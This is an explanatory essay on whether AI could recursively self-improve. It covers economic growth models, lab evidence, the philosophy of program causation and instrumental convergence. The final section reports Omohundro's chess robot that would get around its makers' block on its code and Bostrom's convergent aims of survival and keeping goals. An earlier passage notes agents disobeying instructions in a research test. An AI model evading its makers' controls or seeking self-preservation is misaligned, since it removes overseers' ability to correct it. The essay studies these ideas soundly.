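where γ is the weight on compute. Suppose that the weights are equal, that K and L both start at 1, and that K never changes. When σ is below 1, the term containing L shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and F can never exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table shows how many times greater research effort becomes.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
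|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could only double the speed of research. With an elasticity of 0.8, they could make it 16 times as fast, which would fit ten years of research by a fixed team into seven and a half months. The gain would be smaller if they duplicated each other's work. If λ is 0.5, for example, a sixteenfold increase in effort makes progress only four times as fast. In either case the speedup happens only once, and afterwards ideas keep getting harder to find while effort stays at its ceiling.

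The elasticity therefore changes the condition for explosive growth. In the notation used above, Whitfill and Wu show that the condition is:

- λ > β, if σ is above 1;
- (1 − γ)λ > β, if σ is exactly 1;
- β < 0, if σ is below 1.

The earlier values of 0.5 for λ and 0.3 for β gave an r of 1.2, so progress accelerated. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the same values give an r of only 0.95, and progress fades. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, which would mean that discoveries make later ones easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

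The estimate of the elasticity σ comes from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company will buy four times as much compute per employee when σ is 2, but only 41% more when σ is 0.5. The slope of this relationship gives the estimate.

The result was 2.58, well above 1, which would leave an explosion possible. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments uses more compute as the models grow. This model gave an estimate of −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so more thinking would be almost useless without more experiments.

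The two estimates conflict because compute got much cheaper relative to wages while full-sized experiments got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. In the first model, they were switching to a good substitute as it became cheaper. In the second, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

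Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate for the same company and year, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, puts experiments at 90% of research and development compute and final training runs at 10%. The size of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The assumption weakens the second model most, because it means that the number of full-sized experiments never changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of that model's equation, which makes its very close fit to the data less impressive.

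The first estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies a cap on research effort. At 0.89, with equal weights, the cap would be about 325 times the starting level, though the margin of error includes 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which has Whitfill and Wu among its authors, calls their findings inconclusive.

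Better researchers might ease the limit by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-sized result, the compute for one large experiment would be enough for a thousand small ones. Human researchers already do this to some extent. A fixed ability to do it does not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but they would change if each generation of AI were better at it than the last.

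### How short can a round get?

Recursive self-improvement comes in rounds, because a successor cannot do any research until it is built, but the equations so far treat improvement as continuous. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that it matters more than the size of the gains.

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

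1. the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
2. the gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

If the rounds take infinite time in total, only finitely many finish before any given date, so their finite gains add up to a finite total. If the rounds take finite time in total, infinitely many finish by the end of that time, and their gains raise A past every level before then.

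The rounds must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If each round is 10% shorter than the last, an endless series of them takes ten times as long as the first round. But if the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, so the series never ends, even though the hundredth round takes less than four days and the first million take about 14 years.

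If rounds of self-improvement don't get shorter, ability never becomes infinite, however large the gain from each round. Imagine an AI whose ability starts at 2 and squares on the first of every month. After a year its ability is a number with 1,234 digits, but its ability will always be finite. Ord's theorem therefore shows that the equation Ȧ = kA^r predicts infinity too readily, not that self-improvement would be slow. Under that equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. But growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential, and it can continue in that way without ever becoming infinite.

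Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the best-known series of shrinking rounds in 1985. He supposed that computers double in speed every two years and that AIs take over the research behind this speedup. The AIs run on the computers they improve, so after the first doubling they work twice as fast and need one year for the next. The rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so infinitely many rounds take a total of 4 years. Hutter calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity.

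If no round can take less than three months, perhaps because training a new system always takes that long, the first four rounds go as before, and after 3 years and 9 months the computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on each doubling takes three months, so growth is exponential, though still 16-fold a year. At the end of year 4, when Solomonoff's series reaches infinity, the gain is 32-fold. It is 512-fold after 5 years and more than 500 million-fold after 10.

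Solomonoff's example involves new computers, so it does not apply directly to a fixed stock of hardware. Eth and Davidson considered a version with fixed hardware, in which an AI improves its design so that the next system trains and runs faster. They do not claim that this could continue indefinitely, and Ord expects training time to reach some minimum.

The time each round of improvement takes depends heavily on what is being improved. According to Ord, it takes decades to replace the machines that print the most advanced chips, months to improve how a model is trained, and seconds to rewrite the code around a model. Improvement on fixed hardware doesn't have to wait for new machines, but it also doesn't gain from better chips. An agent that keeps rewriting the code around an unchanged model can go through rounds fastest, but it will probably run out of useful changes. The Darwin Gödel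 Machine works this way, and its rounds averaged about four hours.

If generation time has a floor and each round brings a similar percentage gain, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AIs take over and the rounds shorten, and settles into much faster exponential growth. It then levels off as the systems approach some limit, such as the best that their hardware or training data allow. He adds that the middle phases could be dangerous even if the curve keeps an ordinary shape, because research at ten times the present speed would bring a decade of progress every year.

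### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

So far, A has stood for efficiency, which adds speed or copies but no new abilities. Ord points out that models like his therefore describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

Hutter distinguishes speed from intelligence by imagining a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world. If engineers double the speed of the whole simulation, the inhabitants have the same thoughts and conversations they would have had anyway. They notice nothing unless they can see the outside world, which seems to slow down. If the engineers speed up one inhabitant and leave her surroundings alone, she has more time to think between events and should make better decisions, but she learns nothing extra from those events.

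Computers can already play some games perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, so a faster chip would not improve their play. But perfect chess is beyond any computer we could build, so chess programs can always get better. Like Chalmers, Hutter doubts that people are close to the upper limit of general intelligence, though he cannot rule it out.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recounts a similar point from Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human player at chess, no matter how fast it thinks. This is a fair objection to the view that speed alone is enough, but it has less force against the software-only model, which begins with AIs that can already do the work of human researchers. A sped-up team of these AIs might well find an algorithm that makes the next system more capable. Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound because the AIs could always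 spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent instead of more efficient.

Hutter also doubts that adding individuals to a group makes it more intelligent. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and its quality. If he is right, L in Jones's equation could rise a thousandfold without producing any idea that was beyond the original researchers. The parameter λ is meant to allow for wasted effort, but it is the same for easy problems and hard ones.

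Hutter says that an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware "seems implausible", even with better algorithms, but he gives little argument for this. A fixed computer puts some limit on how intelligent its programs can be, but as in chess, the limit may be much too far away to matter. An explosion requires that today's software waste most of what its hardware could do. One piece of evidence suggests that earlier software did. Cunningham and colleagues report that training a model to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 on a basic measure of prediction now takes about 1/700 of the time.

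Some abilities might lag even after a very large gain in efficiency. Ord thinks that a system with unlimited compute might still perform poorly on problems whose answers a computer cannot check. To allow for what Chalmers called a correlation obstacle, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms and are the only ones the feedback loop requires, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy.

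### Evidence from AI companies and researchers

Companies do not publish the figures needed to determine λ, β and σ, so outsiders have to rely on opinions, case studies and rough calculations.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

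Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some academics attributed the company researchers' view to their employers' need to impress investors, and some company researchers said that academics had not seen how fast the work was going. Both explanations may be right. The sample was not random, and people who don't take the subject seriously are less likely to spend an hour discussing it. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, when participants said that current systems could handle software tasks of at most one or two hours.

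Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its software. Anthropic also said that the models were still weak at choosing which problems to work on. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research. If writing code took up 40% of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, she would work about 1.7 times as fast, and further improvements in AI programming would not help her.

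Cunningham and colleagues expect effects of this kind to produce "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, training as a whole can become at most twice as efficient. During the spurt, though, the efficiency gains might look like the start of an explosion.

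*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tests AI agents on whole research projects instead of programming alone. The agents investigated questions from two papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not published, so the agents could not have seen the answers. They then wrote their own papers, which the original scientists reviewed. The agents managed all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. According to the logs, agents disobeyed instructions and repeatedly made the same kinds of mistake. Two cases are very few, and the reviewers were judging rivals to their own work. Still, the result fits what many of the interviewed researchers had expected, that AI would learn to carry out research before it learned to do good research.

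In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published the most direct attempt to measure the feedback loop. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that each one-point rise must increase the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or training compute. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would have to quadruple, but at the estimated rate it rises about 2.4-fold.

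On these figures, AI progress would not currently accelerate on a fixed stock of hardware. The authors call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends heavily on the engineers' reports. They see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising lately, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

A reading above 15% would not prove that an explosion had begun, either. Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of the process, so no measurement over a limited period can settle the question. He suggests that the leading companies report their generation times, particularly for the two main stages of training, because a minimum duration for those stages would limit the speed of the whole process.

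## Does a computation have effects of its own?

Anyone who measures the feedback loop assumes that a better AI system causes a better successor. But when a program designs something, transistors do all the physical work, switching one another on and off until a file appears on a disk. In principle, an engineer could explain why each transistor switched without mentioning the program. Some philosophers conclude that only the hardware has effects, and that the program is just a way of describing it. If so, it seems odd to credit a new model with an improvement when the company kept the same chips.

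### Searle on programs and simulations

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued that computation is something people read into a machine. A home computer contains voltages, and people treat one voltage as 0 and another as 1. They could use almost anything else, and Ned Block had described logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese. Searle contrasted computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but nobody claims to be able to make one out of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer doesn't have to produce any particular physical effect, because all that matters is how people assign the 0s and 1s.

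It seemed to follow that everything is a computer under some description. Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecules moving in it had the program's structure. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably avoid this result. His deeper objection was that a physical process counts as a computation only relative to someone who interprets it. Similarly, a rock shaped like a chair functions as a chair only for people who use it as one.

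Searle concluded that a program has "no causal powers other than those of the implementing medium". He admitted that this leaves a puzzle, because people who work with computers constantly give causal explanations that mention programs. For example, they say that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi rather than emacs. Searle replied that such an explanation identifies a pattern, which lets us predict later stages from earlier ones, and refers indirectly to the programmer's intentions.

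The appeal to intentions does not seem right. If a fault corrupts the stored copy of vi, the key may do something else even though the programmer's intentions have not changed. Nobody chose the individual numbers in a trained language model, yet changing them changes what the model writes.

Searle also argued that a simulation does not generally explain what it simulates. A weather program does not explain how a hurricane works, and a simulated hurricane does not make anyone wet. The word processor he was typing on simulated an old-fashioned typewriter, but no sane person, he wrote, would conclude that typewriters work by running word-processing programs.

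This is correct, but the word processor still produced the text of his lecture. A simulated typewriter can produce real text, even though simulated rain is not real rain. Designing an AI system is more like typing than raining, because much of the result consists of code, settings and training data. If a simulated engineer writes a training program, people can run it, but a simulated chip factory produces no real chips.

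Searle thought a computer could "obviously" simulate the brain, just as it can simulate the weather or the stock market, but he claimed that the program would not by itself give the computer a mind. He contrasted a person who does long division by consciously following the rules with a machine that gets the same answer but only behaves as if it were following them.

### Can a rock run any program?

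Hilary Putnam had already given a detailed argument for something like Searle's claim about the wall, in a 1988 book. His argument concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, examined it using a rock and a machine that alternates between two states, A and B:

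1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it.
2. Take the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, and call the rock's states during successive minutes s₁ to s₇.
3. Define a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇", and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆".
4. Let a stand for A and b for B. The rock then goes through the series ABABABA, just as the machine would.

The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. If it showed that rocks really run programs, we would learn nothing about a company's computers from being told that the company is running a better program.

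Chalmers replied that the method matches only what happened in those seven minutes. A system runs a program only if it would move from state a to state b however it got into a. With slightly different weather, the rock might have gone from a to something else. The rule must also hold for states that never came up. If the machine's rule takes it from C to D, the rock must have a state that corresponds to C and would lead to the state that corresponds to D.

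Chalmers then found a way to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which goes reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a separate series of states, so the rock has enough states to represent the automaton states that a particular run never reaches. Such a rock satisfies the stricter condition for every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concluded that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, since they cannot respond to anything.

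Adding input helps less than one might expect. Chalmers showed that a simple device that always prints 0 counts as running a complicated program that checks whether a number is prime and then prints 0 either way, if the device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. To avoid this, he required the program's state to have separate parts, each corresponding to a different region of the machine, and the regions to affect one another as the program specifies.

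A rock has almost no chance of meeting that requirement for a complicated program. A system that met it just by recording everything would have to grow at every step. With only three parts, it would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers acknowledged that his definition still wrongly includes such impossibly large systems. It may also wrongly exclude some real computers, because they move data around in memory instead of keeping each part in its own place.

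On this account, an observer can choose whether to describe a laptop as running a game or the operating system underneath it, but can't make a wall run WordStar by describing it differently. The difference is objective enough for engineering purposes because the laptop, unlike the wall, responds to new input as the program specifies.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered Chalmers by defending a weaker result. He argued that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the trace of a program, the series of states in one particular run. This may matter to a theory of consciousness. Tim Maudlin had asked how blocking an unused connection could change what anyone is experiencing. But a trace is not enough to design a successor, because an AI researcher has to respond to test results that nobody knew in advance. A recording of a chess champion's moves will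 not beat a new opponent for the same reason.

Chalmers's definition also leaves open which physical systems count as computers. Shagrir (2006) describes the problem as telling desktops and brains apart from planetary systems, digestive systems and washing machines. On the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process states according to a rule that depends on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. This excludes planetary systems, which have no function, and stomachs, whose function depends on chemistry. Only something with a function can malfunction, as a calculator does when it gives 54 for 7 × 8.

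Searle could object that a calculator's function still depends on observers, because it comes from the people who make and use the calculator. That is a reasonable point about the word "function", but a training run would still finish if everyone forgot what the data centre was for.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Even if it is a fact that a machine runs a certain program, Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument casts doubt on whether the program causes anything. Kim was writing about minds and brains, but his reasoning applies equally well to software and chips.

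The argument uses the idea of supervenience. A program supervenes on the physical state of a computer if the program cannot change without some physical change. The two are still distinct, because the same program can run on different chips. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the principle behind the argument as the claim that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. Applied to a program that designs a successor, the argument goes as follows:

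1. Suppose that the running program M causes B, the appearance of the successor's design on a disk.
2. Physical events have sufficient physical causes, so some physical state P of the chips is enough to bring about B.
3. M supervenes on P but is distinct from it.
4. If P is enough to bring about B, then nothing distinct that supervenes on P causes B.
5. So M does not cause B, which contradicts the first step.

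One possible solution is that the program running on a given occasion might be the same thing as the physical state of the chips, in which case it causes whatever that state causes. Many philosophers resist this because they want to be able to say that the same program can run on different machines.

If Kim's argument succeeds, it applies to people too. An engineer's decision to try a new algorithm supervenes on the state of her brain, so it would not cause the new algorithm either. The argument is therefore no reason to think that programs are worse than engineers at designing successors.

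### Causes that make a difference

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reject the fourth step. They understand a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect. F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold:

- in relevantly similar situations where F is present, G is present;
- in relevantly similar situations where F is absent, G is absent.

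They borrow an example from Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon has learned to peck only at red things. Someone shows it a crimson card, and it pecks. The card's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it doesn't meet the second condition, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet card. The card's being red meets both conditions, so that is the cause.

James Woodward, a leading defender of the interventionist view that causes are things we could change in order to change their effects, discusses an experiment on monkeys. Researchers at Caltech recorded neurons in the monkeys' brains and predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. They were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Their predictions used average firing rates, and many different firing patterns give the same average. According to List and Menzies, the monkey's intention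 caused it to reach and the exact firing pattern did not, because another pattern that realised the same intention would have led to the same movement.

By the same reasoning, the program is often a better candidate for the cause than the chips are. If a company had run its AI designer on a different rack of machines, the exact charges in the chips would have been different, but the design could have been the same. So the exact charges don't meet the second condition, while the program may meet both. List and Menzies call this "downwards exclusion" because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

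This does not always happen. Suppose a design succeeds only because one faulty chip rounds numbers in an unusual way. The same program would have failed on a sound chip, so it does not meet the first condition, and the physical fault is the better candidate for the cause. List and Menzies conclude that whether one level excludes the other depends on the system, and that philosophers cannot settle the question by thinking about causation in general.

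Kim replied to accounts like this that by causation he meant "generation, or effective production and determination", which is stronger than making a difference. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what this stronger relation is. It cannot just be sufficiency, because a man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant but does not cause it.

That reply shows that being sufficient for an effect does not make something its cause, but it does not show that there is no such thing as causal production. Other transistors physically switch each transistor, and facts about which programs make a difference add nothing to the switching. The interventionist answer therefore does not address Kim's question, which may be the right approach if nobody can make the question clear.

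The argument has two other gaps. First, whether a property makes a difference depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. If the only other cards in the pigeon's box are blue and green, then crimson and red both make a difference. Second, an intervention is supposed to change one thing and leave everything else unchanged, but nobody can change a program without changing some of the charges in the computer. An interventionist can reply that the program consists of those charges on this occasion, so there is no need to hold them fixed. A defender of Kim will say this assumes the point in dispute.

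### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, offers another reason to doubt the causal power of computers. According to IIT, a system's consciousness depends on how far its parts, by affecting one another, form a whole that cannot be broken into independent pieces. Its measure of this is called Φ (phi).

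Conventional computers have very low Φ, according to Tononi and Christof Koch. Their reason, as given in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is that each transistor's behavior depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer would probably divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. A simulation, being virtual, would have no causal structure of its own. But IIT does not require biology, so a silicon brain with the right physical connections could be conscious.

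In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied integrated information theory (IIT) to pairs of small systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other and was fully functionally equivalent to it. According to IIT, the two would not have the same experience, whatever the simulated system did. Findlay and colleagues concluded that a computer might simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the brain's neurons, without having human experience.

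If IIT is correct, running the right program is not enough for consciousness, and a program is not a unified cause over and above the chips. But IIT is compatible with a computer behaving as the system it simulates does, and the argument by Findlay and colleagues depends on the two being functionally equivalent. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a network whose signals travel in only one direction has no integrated information (Φ = 0), yet such networks can reproduce any input-output function. A system with no integrated information could therefore produce the same designs as a conscious engineer, though it might need far more parts.

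"Causal power" here refers to a system's effects on itself, so a machine can have very little of it and still greatly affect the world. Koch and Tononi relied on this meaning when Searle objected that information exists only for an observer. According to *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020), they replied that integrated information consists of differences that matter to the system itself. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that two systems can go through the same series of overall states while their components interact in very different ways.

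*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends the view that the right organisation is enough for consciousness. It identifies a system's organisation by how its variables constrain one another when someone disturbs them or changes the input. It rejects matching behaviour as the sole test, because a giant lookup table could pass. This dispute matters a great deal for whether a superintelligent machine could suffer, but it makes no difference to whether the machine could design another one.

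### Replacing the designer

A company could directly test whether the AI models it develops next depend on the model that designs them. It would randomly assign the design work to its best model in some runs and a weaker one in others, giving both the same chips, number of days, data and human help. If the weaker model is smaller, it can make more attempts in that time, and the company should allow this because the test holds the budget fixed. Outside testers would then score the new models without knowing which model had designed them.

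Two further sets of runs would help with the philosophical objections. In one, the company shuffles the best model's weights. The chips then do as many multiplications as before and use about as much power, but the model writes nonsense. In the other, it runs the original model on a different make of chip with the same capacity. A run succeeds if the successor reaches a score set in advance. The figures below are invented.

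| Designer | Chips | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Usual make | 16 |
| Weaker model | Usual make | 4 |
| Best model, shuffled | Usual make | 0 |
| Best model | Different make | 16 |

The first two rows would show that the successor depends on the designing model. The shuffled model's result would rule out the amount of electrical activity as the cause. The last row would suggest that the exact physical state does not matter either, as long as the chips run the same program. If the best model had succeeded only four times on the other chips, the company would have to look for something special about its usual hardware.

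In the similar comparison on the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents differed only in the code around an unchanged language model, so the result is about that code, not the model.

On most theories of causation, results like those in the table could show that the designer is a cause. For an interventionist, such results are what it means for the designer to be a cause. On a counterfactual theory, we need only add that a successful run would probably have failed with the weaker designer. To calculate another of Good's measures of causal tendency, we divide the chance of failure without the cause by the chance of failure with it, then take the logarithm. The weaker model fails in 16 of its 20 runs and the best model in 4 of its 20, so the value is log (0.8 / 0.2), or log 4. This is positive, which means that the best model tends to cause success.

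A follower of Kim would credit the physical state of the chips when they hold the best model. Crediting a new model makes sense even when the chips stay the same, because loading it changes their charges, and those charges affect what happens next. Under IIT, many small parts of the machine would share the credit. Neither view gives any reason to expect the weaker model to do as well as the best one.

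None of these theories implies that one successful test will lead to an explosion. The advantage has to continue from one generation to the next, and it might shrink from 16 successes against 4 in the first round to 10 against 9 in the fifth. A long chain can also be fragile even if every link is causal. List and Menzies discuss an example from David Lewis, who imagines writing a letter of recommendation that gets one candidate a job. Another candidate therefore moves to a distant city, marries and has descendants, who eventually die. Without the letter those descendants would never have lived or died, but hardly anyone would say the letter caused their deaths, since so many small changes would have broken the connection. Similarly, the first self-improving system might lead to superintelligence only through a series of lucky accidents. Good's argument requires each system to produce a better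 one fairly reliably.

The objections of Lucas and Penrose could stop an explosion of programs, because they imply that there is some thinking no program can do. Searle, Kim and the defenders of IIT dispute how to describe the machine's behaviour, but not the behaviour itself. Searle's view is still a problem for the program claim, since whether a system is "nothing but a running program" would depend on who was interpreting it. Describing the system as chips in a certain physical state would avoid this problem. Critics could also refuse to call what the machine does intelligence, but Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. He adds that his argument does not depend on equating intelligence with information-processing, and he thinks it would work equally well for understanding. Searle would deny that a program alone could provide understanding, so he could reject that version of the argument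 while accepting the one about behaviour.

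## Must a self-improving system have goals of its own?

A program that could build a better successor still has to start building it. Chalmers counted a lack of motivation as a defeater, which leaves open where a system's motive would come from if it had one. An explosion needs little encouragement from people if almost any goal gives a system a motive to improve itself. But if programs cannot have motives, people will have to provide the direction, at least at the start.

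### How almost any goal could lead to self-improvement

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that the motive to self-improve would arise by itself. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he described several "drives", tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A faster algorithm would help it in every future game, so it has a strong reason to improve its own software. If its makers block access to its code, it would try to get around the block, perhaps by building another machine to run the improved program.

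Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument in its standard form. His *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, where a final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligent machine might want only to count grains of sand. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some things would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill in their tax returns without any such urge, to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want.

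Suppose a program's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It produces a million digits a day, and it could stop for 100 days to rewrite itself to run twice as fast.

| Time left to run | Digits without the rewrite | Digits with the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 150 million | 100 million |
| 200 days | 200 million | 200 million |
| 10 years | 3,650 million | 7,100 million |

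The rewrite is worthwhile only if the goal lasts long enough for the program to make up the lost time. The program also has to look ahead, since all the benefit comes after the first 100 days, and it has to predict that the rewrite will probably work. If it estimates a 50% chance that the rewrite will fail and leave its speed unchanged, the break-even point rises from 200 days to 300.

Many goals don't meet these conditions. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving itself first would just delay the delivery. Bostrom mentions other exceptions, such as an agent that can get reliable expert advice and so has little use for more intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part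 of its brain, which it now has less use for.

However, an agent with a modest goal may not finish quickly. Bostrom points out that an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking forever that it had made them correctly, if it had nothing more useful to do. He expects the motive for self-improvement to be strongest in an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

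This argument explains how a system that already has a goal could acquire another, but not how a system could acquire its first. Omohundro avoids the problem by defining an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and does not require a goal, so by his measure a program that answers any design question brilliantly when asked, and otherwise does nothing, could be superintelligent.

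### Useful things that nobody pursues

Even an agent with a suitable goal may not act on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

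An agent with several goals may turn down an improvement that would help with one of them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the usual picture of an AI as a single-minded optimiser, because people and other evolved agents have no single utility function and their values are not located in a separate part of the mind. Still, an engineer can build a machine that is more single-minded than any animal.

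It is also somewhat unclear what it means for something to help achieve a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of this, and that existing accounts, including the view that helping means raising the probability of success, do not support his more alarming conclusions.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that many AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An intelligence explosion requires much less, since a system that stayed within its budget and improved itself only in ways its owners allowed could still start one. So his bank robbery example weakens the argument that an explosion would be dangerous more than the argument that one could happen.

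Gallow tests the convergence thesis mathematically by asking what an ideally rational agent with random desires would do. The random desires are meant to represent our ignorance of what a superintelligence would want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly defines a convergent goal as one that a "random agent" is likely to choose.

Gallow represents Sia's desires by a number D(W) for each way W that the world could turn out. The expected utility of an option A is

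EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if she chooses A. With only two options, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With three or more, they slightly favour options with predictable results. If the numbers D(W) come independently from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of EU(A) is

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²).

The expected utility of an option that could lead to many different outcomes is an average over all of them, so it is usually middling and less likely to be the highest.

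Suppose that two of Sia's options each have a certain outcome, while the third, improving herself, could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes. The standard deviation of the third option's expected utility is then half that of the others. She has about a 28% chance of choosing it, compared with 36% for each of the others. Gallow suggests that self-improvement may in fact be less predictable than its alternatives, because Sia cannot know in advance what she would choose to do with greater intelligence.

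His other results are less discouraging. Sia is more likely to choose options that allow her further choices, because the best of many outcomes usually beats any particular one. For example, if she can take a prize today or wait and choose from nine others, and her desires for all ten come from the same distribution, there is only a 10% chance that she likes today's prize best. Self-improvement might give her more such options. But Gallow warns against treating a bias towards more choices as a bias towards power or survival. The same bias could lead her to play Russian roulette if surviving a round let her choose again and the safe option ended the game.

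Nobody intends to build an AI with random desires, though. Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that we should treat Sia's desires as random, but notes that a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task. This matters for an intelligence explosion because companies train systems to do AI research. If such a system has any goal, it could well be to make AI better. It would then build successors as part of that goal, without first having to discover that they were useful for some other goal.

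A goal can also be a reason not to build a successor. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, considers an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which could get far more metal with the help of another AI that specialised in accumulating power. The specialist would be more powerful than its maker and have different interests, so it would keep all the resources for itself, including its maker's. The paperclip AI therefore never switches it on.

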